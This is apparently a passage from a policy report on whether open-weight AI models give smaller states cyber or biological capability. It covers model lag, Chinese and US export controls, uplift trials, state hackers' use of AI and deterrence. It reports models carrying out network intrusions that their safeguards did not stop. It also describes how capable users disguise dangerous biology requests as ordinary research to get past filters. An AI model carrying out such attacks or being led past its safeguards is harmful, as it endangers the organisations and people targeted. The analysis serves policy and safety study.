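On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

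The American models had their system-level safeguards switched off for these tests, so their scores reflect what someone who stole the weights might get. A paying customer would usually get less. For a state choosing between an open model and the public version of a closed one, the practical gap on prohibited tasks is therefore smaller than the difference between 32 and 76 percent.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attacks, a model trained this way would have learned programming from Fable but little about exploits. This is plausible, but the result can be explained without it. Kimi K3 came out only three months after the April jumps, so a model four to seven months behind would not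 yet have caught up. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than overall, the opposite of what we would expect if blocked outputs generally held Chinese models back.

### A short lag and a wide gap

A follower can be 4 to 7 months behind the leaders and still score less than half as high, because the gap in scores depends on how much the leaders improved in that time. GLM-5.2 matched models from February. The leaders made an unusually large improvement in April, so the gap in scores widened even though the follower had not slowed down.

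How far a model appears to trail the leaders also depends on the choice of tasks. Only 8 of AISI's 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, while ExploitBench consists entirely of flaws in one of the most heavily attacked programs in the world. A model can be close to the leaders on AISI's tasks and far behind on ExploitBench.

The lag can also be measured only after the follower has caught up. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for the April models, open models would match them between August and November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the next version, GLM-5.3, in October. Running it on the same tasks would be a good test of whether the lag holds after a large jump in capability. If GLM-5.3 fell well short of Mythos Preview, the estimate would apply to ordinary progress but not to the advances that matter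 most.

Published models matter for premise 2 because a state may get them much sooner than it could afford to train its own. A mid-tier state with $10 million would wait between one and a half and four and a half years for the cost of a $1 billion training run to fall within its budget. If a Chinese developer publishes a model of similar ability, the state may have that ability within months of its first appearance, and would pay only for the chips to run the model. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but a few months is not long to repair software that hospitals and power companies have used for years. The lag in biology is much less certain because nobody has measured it in the same way.

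### Whether China will keep publishing

All of this depends on decisions made in a frontier state. Chinese developers publish the best open models, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Beijing could stop them.

China has so far had good reasons to allow open release of its models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe open release as a response to the country's shortage of compute. It spreads Chinese models without requiring China to run them for everyone, gives Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for, and takes advantage of the lack of American laws on published weights. They also see Beijing moving towards a tiered system, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

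In July, according to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions:

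- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the first threshold, since the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceed the second, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed it too. The third is worded so loosely that it could cover almost any well-known model. The draft would also ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code.

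CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets China's draft export controls as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models. But developers could still release open models fairly freely under the draft. It exempts weights that are already public. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let exports go ahead once a company registers them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The controls would not cover access through websites and apps. Developers may also hurry to publish before the rules take effect.

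It is unclear whether the automatic licence would cover the first release of a very capable model. Registration has been compulsory since October, and the form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. In late November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, described the scope of both the controls and the registration as unsettled. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

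A licensing system would also let Beijing choose who gets its models. The ministry says the draft is needed because "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire the technology. It doesn't say it would refuse a friendly government. If China stopped publishing weights but licensed them to partners, terrorists and small states might lose access while Russia kept it.

### American policy

The United States has never restricted weights that are already public. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department judged at the time that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

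The June 2026 export controls were the first that the United States placed on an AI model rather than on chips, according to Lawfare. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company anywhere could download and run. Restricting a closed model may therefore have helped an open competitor.

In August the White House presented a plan for testing new models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American press accounts, adds that the tests are voluntary and apply to closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Open models might have to undergo them later if they made a breakthrough. The plan thus exempts the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody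 can recall after release. In November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but this would not stop other governments from using them.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. One is chips, which a state needs to run any model it downloads. Another is the developer's decision whether to publish a model, and developers in China now make most of those decisions for the most capable open models.

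### The case for open release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, IBM and many other companies also signed, compares open models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet and many American military systems. Several signatories sell the chips or servers used to run open models, but others without that interest make similar arguments. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalising them would let other countries take the lead in open models.

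Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate. Daily Sabah reports that, according to Nvidia, the filters on closed models couldn't distinguish the defender's requests from an attacker's, while GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines and analysed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. A closed developer could meet some of this need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but it would have to decide whom to trust and might refuse a hospital in a country out of favour with Washington.

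These arguments are strong for most models and most uses. They are weaker for a model that could help kill millions of people, because defenders can get the benefits later or by other means, while a release can't be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes assessing each model's risks to decide how open it should be. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get legal permission to cooperate against theft and distillation. Both proposals would leave most open models available and hold back only the most dangerous. However, they need tests that can identify a dangerous model before its release, and they fail if one capable developer elsewhere ignores them.

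Even a complete halt to open releases would affect only future capabilities. States that have downloaded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can keep using them, improve them with their own data and train other models on their outputs. To get beyond that level, they would have to use accounts with closed-model providers, steal models or train their own, and they would wait longer. Beijing and Washington therefore partly control the length of the lag, and have so far mostly chosen not to extend it.

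## What AI adds to a state's power to cause a catastrophe

To kill millions of people, a government with a capable model also needs laboratories or access to other countries' networks, people who can do the work, and a means of delivery. Uplift is the help an actor gets from AI beyond what the actor could already do. Anthropic applied this idea when it launched its Fable 5 model, defining the danger as information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that they couldn't have got elsewhere.

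The same answer from an AI model gives some actors more uplift than others. A novice lacks knowledge, practical skill and equipment. A small group of experts may have the knowledge but little money, no secure site and nobody who has made a weapon before. A state programme has laboratories, a budget and permanent staff, and no police force is looking for it.

### Two opposed inferences about states

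Some people think states gain little from AI because they already employ experts who give the kind of advice a model does, while others think states gain the most because only they can turn good advice into a working weapon.

*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Participants stressed that the makers of a biological weapon need more than the agent itself. They also need the skills to produce it in quantity, store it, transport it and deliver it, and AI can help with these skills but cannot replace them.

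Suppose an actor must get through five such stages and AI helps only with the first, developing the agent. The probabilities below are invented.

| Actor | First stage, without and with AI | Each later stage | All five, without AI | All five, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10%, 50% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| Small expert group | 50%, 70% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| State with good laboratories but no weapons specialists | 20%, 60% | 90% | 13% | 39% |
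| State with an experienced programme | 90%, 95% | 90% | 59% | 62% |

The novice's chance rises fivefold but is still only one in 20,000. The experienced programme gains three percentage points, which fits the first inference. The state without specialists, which has a modern biotechnology industry but has never made such weapons, gains the most, at 26 points, which fits the second. Both inferences can therefore be right about different states.

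Novices still matter because there could be many of them. If a thousand made a serious attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent. Only a few states are candidates, so the risk from them depends more on the chance that each attempt succeeds and on whether they would try at all.

### Which states have biological weapons programmes

In its annual report on compliance with arms control treaties, the US State Department (2025) reaches different conclusions about Russia, North Korea and Iran under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans these weapons. The April 2025 report covers 2024.

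The department concludes that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. It cites a multi-million-dollar renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russia states in its annual declarations that it has nothing new to report.

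North Korea also has an offensive programme, according to the department, and has had some capability since at least the 1960s. It can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins and can edit genes.

The finding on Iran is weaker. The department says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes and keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate medical research into weapons production if its leaders ask. It is unknown whether the leaders ordered this flexibility. The finding also predates the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, which may have changed what the country can do.

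Russia is closest to the last row of the table. Its specialists already know how to make the traditional agents, so a model that explains them adds little. Iran may be closer to the row above, since it has capable laboratories but, on this evidence, no standing production. For such a state, AI might mainly shorten the time between deciding to make a weapon and having one, which would give other governments less warning.

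The department mentions AI only in its section on China. It says China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. If the tools are public, Russia, North Korea and Iran can get them too.

Some workshop participants doubted how serious the state threat is, because little public evidence supports the official assessments. Outsiders can check very little, since the programmes are unusually secret and research on vaccines can look much like research on weapons. American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. Still, participants largely accepted that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can almost certainly develop biological weapons, and that Russia and North Korea probably hold significant stockpiles.

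A stockpile doesn't necessarily give a state the means to kill millions. Buchanan and colleagues report that the mid-twentieth-century American and Soviet programmes concentrated on destroying crops and livestock. Destroying them could in principle cause mass starvation, but nobody knows how well the weapons would have worked, because tests don't reproduce the conditions of real use. AI advice doesn't remove that uncertainty. A contagious pathogen could do far more damage than most traditional agents, but it could also spread back to the country that released it.

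### A trial with 153 novices

The best public experiment on AI uplift in biology is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

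Participants worked alone towards five goals that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone first had safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but they received no laboratory protocols or information about the equipment. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The judges did not know who had used AI.

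Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The trial therefore shows no sign of a large effect but cannot rule out a moderate one.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

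The models helped least with assembling DNA, because they often proposed wrong sequences and materials. Participants' confidence in their AI fell during the trial, and both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

All of this is weak evidence about states. A state programme employs people who can already do the tasks that most of these students failed. It would ask a model about problems its own specialists had not solved, and the trial included no such problems. The trial also ended with a harmless virus in a laboratory, so it did not test storage, transport or delivery.

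The trial is only weak evidence about the models of 2026. Newer models may make fewer errors with sequences, and users with another year of AI experience may use them more effectively. Users' manual skill will probably improve more slowly, since a model can describe a technique but the user still has to practise it.

### What small groups have managed

Evidence on small expert groups comes mainly from history. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. It tried to use biological agents and failed, then released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, treats Aum's experience as a reason to doubt that al-Qaeda could have carried out a large attack with such weapons.

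The workshop participants thought that groups which want mass death for its own sake are generally too small to make biological weapons, even with AI. Aum was not small, but it also failed. INSS's *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks* (2026), from a research institute of the US National Defense University, takes the opposite view, that gene editing, benchtop automation and AI have spread the capability beyond traditional state laboratories. The workshop summary is not entirely consistent, since its conclusions say that technical barriers "seem low". Part of the disagreement may be explained by the fact that barriers that are low for a state could still be high for a group of twenty people.

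### Anthropic's judgement about well-resourced actors

Anthropic sorts its models by two levels of chemical and biological capability. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, as Anthropic explains in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. At the higher level, CB-2, it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

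In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged Mythos 5.1 the same way in September, again with some uncertainty.

This is the most direct support for the view that states gain a lot. But it is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and the company has not run the model inside a real weapons programme. Anthropic has an incentive to overstate the danger, because a frightening assessment makes the model look powerful, and an incentive to understate it, because crossing its own threshold would put pressure on it to add safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, adds that the newest automated test for the higher level, a task in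 designing RNA sequences, dates from a model released in May. Much work remains between a good score on such a task and a finished weapon, though a state has the staff to do much of it.

A state would also have to get the model without its safeguards. Fable 5, Anthropic's public model of the same class, blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and that access to a frontier model's raw capabilities could speed up state weapons programmes. State scientists are probably better at this than novices, since they can ask the questions a real vaccine laboratory would ask. A filter loose enough for vaccine researchers may therefore let some of the state scientists' requests through.

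Otherwise a state would have to steal the weights or wait for an open model of similar ability.

Uplift could also lead to an accidental pandemic. If AI lets a bioweapons programme test more agents, or lets a country start a programme with inexperienced staff, more people will handle dangerous pathogens, and a pathogen may escape. This could happen even if the state never intends to use its weapons.

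### How state hackers use AI

There is more evidence about cyber operations, because AI companies monitor their customers and publish some of what they find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software. By May, the group was describing a shift from early experiments with AI to its use on an industrial scale.

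In most of the named cases, the groups used AI for fairly ordinary office work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that APT42, an Iranian government group, used AI to find official email addresses and to research business partners its targets might trust. The North Korean group UNC2970 used Google's Gemini model to build profiles of valuable targets from public information. The North Koreans who used Claude to hold remote jobs at American companies relied on it for similarly routine tasks.

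Russian cases involve both hacking and propaganda. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that Russian-language groups had tried to use its models to refine malware (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The groups' language doesn't prove that they worked for the Russian state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm with links to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network.

Chinese groups use AI in much the same ways. One group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini to collect information on individuals in Pakistan, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone with ties to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but edited the same user's status reports on a much larger influence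 effort.

The difference is mainly in how much of an operation the AI handles. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a suspected Chinese actor using Gemini at several stages of one intrusion campaign. The most automated case a company has made public is also Chinese. In November 2025 Anthropic said a state-sponsored group had directed Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The campaign breached only a few, and Claude's output sometimes included false findings.

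No published case shows a Russian, Iranian or North Korean group automating an operation as fully as the Chinese group did. But the Chinese group used an American model, through accounts that a North Korean group might also have obtained under false names. The Chinese group's advantage probably came more from skill and organisation than from China's position at the AI frontier.

North Korea and Iran may gain more than Russia or China from the simplest uses of AI. Security Affairs' *Google* notes that language models remove the poor grammar that used to give away fraudulent messages, and can hold long conversations to win a target's trust. Fluent English was scarce in Pyongyang, and AI now makes it easy to produce. This could matter more than the ability to write a sophisticated exploit in operations that depend on deceiving one employee.

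The published cases are a biased sample and show only the minimum that these states do with AI. Each company sees only its own users, and operators switch between models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. None of the companies can see a group that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, and the most careful groups are the most likely to do this.

### Whether any case came near catastrophe

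In the published cases, the operators used AI for espionage, theft, fraud and propaganda. None of these cases came close to mass death or a lasting loss of human control. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the operators were adding AI to existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it.

States caused more damage than this before they had such tools. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, disabled hundreds of thousands of computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A few weeks later NotPetya, which both governments blame on Russian military intelligence, hit Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and cost an estimated $10 billion. In March 2026 a group with links to Iran claimed to have wiped 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

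These attacks were expensive and some endangered patients, but none killed large numbers of people. To do that, an attacker would probably have to disable power, water or hospitals across a wide area and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. AI could make this more feasible by running many intrusions at once, but a state with few chips can run only a limited number of copies. Also, the public tests that show models completing whole attacks use simulated networks without defenders.

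WannaCry and NotPetya also show that an attacker can lose control of a cyberattack without any AI. Both spread by themselves, and NotPetya infected companies in Russia. A state could similarly cause more damage than it intended if it gave a capable model a loosely worded goal and access to foreign networks.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the next few years, because open models that could complete a simulated company intrusion on their own appeared only in mid-2026, and states have had them for months at most. But it does count against the claim that access to a leading model quickly enables a state to cause a catastrophe, since hackers working for all four governments have used such models for some time.

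### Whether better models cancel the danger from older ones

The second half of premise 2 in the two-power argument is that dangerous capabilities reach other states only after defences are strong enough to withstand them. On this view, the leaders will always have better models than the followers and can use them to protect everyone.

This is plausible for software. Suppose a follower's model can find certain flaws in a widely used program. A leader whose model is six months ahead can find and fix the same flaws first. Copying the fixes costs almost nothing, and once every user has installed them, the follower's model is of little use against that program.

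The difficulty is getting every organisation to install the fixes. Suppose each organisation has ten flaws that the attacker's model could find, the defenders' model has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, and 80 percent of organisations install every fix. The defenders then have about a 60 percent chance of finding all ten, so about 48 percent of organisations end up with no open flaws. A model that found every flaw would raise that to 80 percent, but the other 20 percent would still have open flaws because they don't install every fix.

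WannaCry followed this pattern. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, and the victims were largely organisations that had not applied it. Hospitals and power companies often run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, so its release can increase the danger for those who delay applying it.

A better model helps less against pathogens. It may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Most of those eleven months went on work that a faster design would not have shortened.

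Much of the defence still has to be built. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, and that wastewater testing and genetic monitoring could shorten the delay. It adds that no binding American rule requires all private companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. Such a rule would hinder novices and small groups more than a state that can make its own DNA.

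In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to its list of priority technologies and called for investment in surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and methods for tracing an attack to its source. The Livermore participants were more optimistic, and generally thought new technologies helped defenders more than bioterrorists. They judged that the technologies for a strong defence largely exist but that nobody has combined them into a working system. They also noted that the United States had stood down several of its biosecurity institutions and withdrawn from the World Health Organization.

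Defence is strongest against a pathogen for which a vaccine already exists. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so if an AI model helped someone recreate smallpox, the country would be in less danger than most others, which hold far less vaccine. No stockpile would exist for a new pathogen, and a defender's lead in AI would help only if a vaccine arrived before the disease had spread.

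The countries most exposed to an attack may not be the ones with the best models. According to Buchanan and colleagues, North Korea probably intends to use biological weapons over large areas of South Korea in a major war. American models could help design the countermeasures, but people in South Korea would need them before the attack or within days of it.

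## Whether deterrence and regime survival hold such states back

Premise 3 of the two-power argument is that non-frontier states with a catastrophic weapon will choose never to use it. Its defenders assume that rulers want above all to stay in power. On their account, if an attack killed millions, the victims or their allies would trace it and retaliate, and the attacker's rule would end. A pandemic would also reach the attacker's own people, and a runaway AI system might damage the country that released it. Rulers should therefore prefer espionage, theft and sabotage, which they can keep small and deny.

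This reasoning depends on four conditions. The victims must be able to find out who attacked them. The ruler must believe that the victims can and will hit back. The ruler must control the people who hold the weapon. The ruler must also have something left to lose.

A small calculation shows how much a ruler's own prospects matter. Suppose he cares only about staying in power, and has a chance q of doing so if he doesn't attack. If he attacks, there is a probability a that the victims identify him and retaliate, which leaves him a chance d of keeping power. If they don't, his chance is r. Attacking helps him if

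(1 − a) × r + a × d > q

The same threat can restrain one government and not another, as some invented figures illustrate. A secure ruler might have a q of 95 percent and an r of 97 percent. If retaliation would certainly end his rule, so that d is zero, he gains from attacking only when the probability of retaliation is below about 2 percent. A ruler who expects to fall might have a q of 10 percent and an r of 30 percent. With d still zero, he gains whenever that probability is below 67 percent. If his enemies are already doing all they can to overthrow him, retaliation may not worsen his prospects. In that case d equals q, and he gains even when retaliation is almost certain.

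### Iraq in 1991

Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with poison gas in the 1980s. The American-led coalition expected gas attacks when it drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, but none came. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Poison Gas--a Mystery for the Allies* (1991), the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, said he didn't know why but thanked God for it.

The Federation of American Scientists considers fear of retaliation the most likely reason for Iraq's restraint. That January, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. Most of the senior Iraqi officers the coalition interrogated believed Saddam knew Bush would respond in a way Iraq could not accept.

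Saddam took the nuclear threat seriously. According to The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017), he told his advisers a month before invading Kuwait that the Americans, the British or the Israelis would use atomic weapons against him if things went badly. But he said that he would then have to use chemical and biological weapons, because they were all he had. Iraqi troops also set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, although Bush's letter had warned against that too. The threat alone therefore can't explain Iraq's conduct.

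Captured Iraqi records have not settled whether deterrence kept Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons in the Gulf War. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013) used them to test a range of explanations for why Iraq did not use such weapons against Israel, and found that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, concludes that deterrence succeeded, but because of several factors rather than any single policy. It rejects technical difficulties as a full explanation, because the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and Iraqi missiles were reaching Israel and Saudi Arabia. At the front, though, bombing had cut units off from their commanders and supplies, and many of the munitions were unreliable.

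Saddam also still had something to lose, since the coalition wanted him out of Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad. He believed it stopped because of his weapons, according to another Washington Institute paper. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that he had already learned from the war with Iran how much they mattered to his regime's survival. If he was saving them for a threat to his rule, his restraint in 1991 is weak evidence of what he would have done under one. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that missile crews had advance orders to fire chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. When American troops did advance on Baghdad in 2003, Iraq no longer had any militarily significant stock of these weapons.

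### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Soviet leaders could probably have started a pandemic at any time over about two decades, but never did.

That supports premise 3, though less than it first appears to. Fear of American nuclear weapons gave Moscow a good reason for restraint, but Moscow also never fought a direct war with the United States, which was the situation it had built its own weapons for.

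Deterrence may have stopped Soviet leaders from using biological weapons, but it did not stop them from making the weapons, and it did not make the laboratories safe. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, apparently because workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected, the Soviet programme also kept tonnes of smallpox, which, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person.

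### Syria and the choice of victims

In August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The attack killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. A year earlier President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line. He prepared to strike, then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its arsenal. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but the Syrian air force used sarin again in 2017, after which the United States fired missiles at an airbase. When the air force used chlorine in 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three chemical sites. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

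International investigators traced gas attacks to Assad's forces, so attribution worked, but the threatened reply was too weak to deter him. Neither set of retaliatory strikes endangered his rule, whereas gas helped him retake ground from rebels who did endanger it.

Yet Assad never used gas against Israel, which repeatedly bombed targets in Syria and could have retaliated with overwhelming force. Saddam gassed Iranians and Kurds but did not gas the US-led coalition. Both men used chemical weapons where they expected little punishment. This suggests that deterrence protects the United States and its close allies fairly well, but gives much less protection to people without a powerful protector.

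Neither ruler had a weapon that could kill millions, and a contagious pathogen would spread beyond the people a ruler chose to attack. That is a real reason for restraint, but it can restrain a ruler only if he believes it. He might expect to protect his supporters by vaccinating them in advance or closing the borders. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 and still announced a Covid-19 outbreak in May 2022, so a ruler who relied on isolation could be badly wrong, and the pathogen would already be spreading when he found out.

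### Rulers who expect to fall

Political scientists call the behaviour of leaders with nothing left to lose "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model a leader whose citizens can't tell whether the decision to fight was a good one, so they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. Once defeat looks likely, a worse defeat would leave the leader no worse off, while a victory, however unlikely, would keep the leader in office. Such a leader may prolong or widen a war that the country would be better off ending.

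Elected leaders can face the same temptation. Chatham House's *Netanyahu’s biggest gamble* (2026) argues that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, bet in an election year that war with Iran would improve his chances of political survival. That is a commentator's reading of his motives, but a leader can have this incentive whether or not the country is revisionist.

Nazi Germany, the most extreme historical case, offers mixed evidence. By early 1945 Adolf Hitler had nothing left to lose, and Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agents that the Allies did not possess, but he never used them on the battlefield. Historians have suggested that German experts wrongly believed the Allies had nerve agents too, and that Germany no longer had the aircraft to deliver its own. In March, Hitler did order the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and power stations, but many of the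 officials responsible did not carry it out.

Discussions of premise 3 rarely mention that subordinates may refuse to carry out an attack. AI could weaken this safeguard. A large chemical attack needs many officers and technicians, any of whom may refuse if they think they have a future after the regime. A few loyal operators could launch a cyberattack with many copies of a model, and a model with its safeguards removed would not refuse.

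Deterrence could also succeed nearly every time and still leave a noticeable risk. Suppose twenty states hold a catastrophic capability, each averages one crisis that threatens its government every thirty years, and 99 rulers in 100 hold back in such a crisis. The chance of at least one attack over ten years is about 6.5 percent. With two states it would be about 0.7 percent. These numbers are again invented, but a capability that spreads to more governments will sooner or later belong to one that is about to fall.

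### Iran in the war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and top military commanders. President Donald Trump urged Iranians to take control of their country. Iran's government had unusually strong reason to think that its enemies meant to remove it, so its conduct since then is a useful test of premise 3.

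Iran openly fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, where it also hit energy facilities, Davenport reports in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (2026). On the first day alone, it sent 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates, according to the Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*. In March it struck a desalination plant in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported, in a region that depends on such plants for drinking water. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil. In early December a senior Iranian official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. Oil then cost over 30 percent more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The speaker of parliament had earlier said that if Iran could not export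 oil from the Gulf, nobody else would, CBS News reported.

Premise 3 predicts limited, deniable attacks. Iran's attacks were neither, but they were selective. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes a strategy of attrition, in which Iran chose ports, energy sites and supply centres to wear down its enemies while keeping options for later. On this account, its milder responses in 2024 and 2025 were also deliberate. Planning for a long war suggests that Iran's government still expected to survive.

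There is no confirmed case of Iran using chemical or biological weapons in the war, but it may have had few to use. Military Times' *Iran's other would-be WMD program lies in ruins* (2026) quotes Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran, who sees signs of a "threshold capability", meaning industries and research that could produce weapons fairly soon after Iran decided to make them, but not a dedicated programme with agents and delivery systems. American and Israeli strikes also destroyed several of the sites involved. According to Davenport, Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably intact but out of reach under the rubble of earlier strikes.

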